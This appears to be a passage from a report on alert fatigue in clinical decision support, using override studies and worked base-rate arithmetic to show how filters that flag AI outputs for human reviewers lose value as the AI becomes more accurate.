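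A high override rate doesn't prove that doctors are ignoring useful warnings. Suppose 20 of every 100 alerts point to a real danger. A doctor who judges every alert correctly overrides the 80 false alarms, while one who overrides 80% of alerts without reading them has the same override rate but dismisses about 16 of the 20 real dangers. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that the share of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2% to over 90%, so real hospitals may include both kinds of doctor. Only five of the 44 studies examined what happened to patients.

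Alert fatigue is the tendency to ignore alerts because there are too many of them or because too few are relevant. In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found that only one defined the term in a way researchers could measure. Only three reported how many overrides were inappropriate. Ray and colleagues also warn that cutting alerts may not help if doctors are dismissing one type because they misjudge its importance. In that case, explaining the danger more clearly might work better.

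Some hospitals have reduced the number of alerts anyway. Valley Children's Healthcare in California cut its alerts by 52%, according to Children's Hospital Association's *How One Hospital Reduced EMR Alerts by 52%* (2026). In the study that included the physician survey, removing about 13,000 non-critical alerts a month did not significantly change prescribing. The removed alerts apparently had little effect, but this doesn't show that physicians read the remaining ones more carefully.

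As the AI improves, warnings on its outputs could run into the same problem. Suppose a filter flags 80% of wrong outputs and 5% of right ones.

| Per 1,000 outputs | AI right 80% of the time | AI right 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs flagged | 160 of 200 | 8 of 10 |
| Right outputs flagged | 40 of 800 | about 50 of 990 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 80% | 14% |

The filter spots errors equally well in both columns, but with the better AI, about six in seven flags are false alarms. A reviewer who discovers this has good reason to stop reading the flags.

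Withholding the flagged outputs would avoid relying on the reviewer's attention, but about 86% of those outputs would be right. For the reviewer in the earlier worked example, whose break-even point was 67%, withholding them would do more harm than good. A developer would need to make the filter more selective as the AI improved, whether it triggered warnings or withheld outputs. PRAIM's selective software showed radiologists an alert on fewer than one scan in a hundred, and they changed their decision after nearly half of the alerts.

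Ray and colleagues recommend measuring alert fatigue as a significant and lasting fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline. A hospital could do this for AI flags by comparing the share of wrong outputs its reviewers reject in the first month with the share they reject a year later. It should also count the correct outputs they reject at both times.
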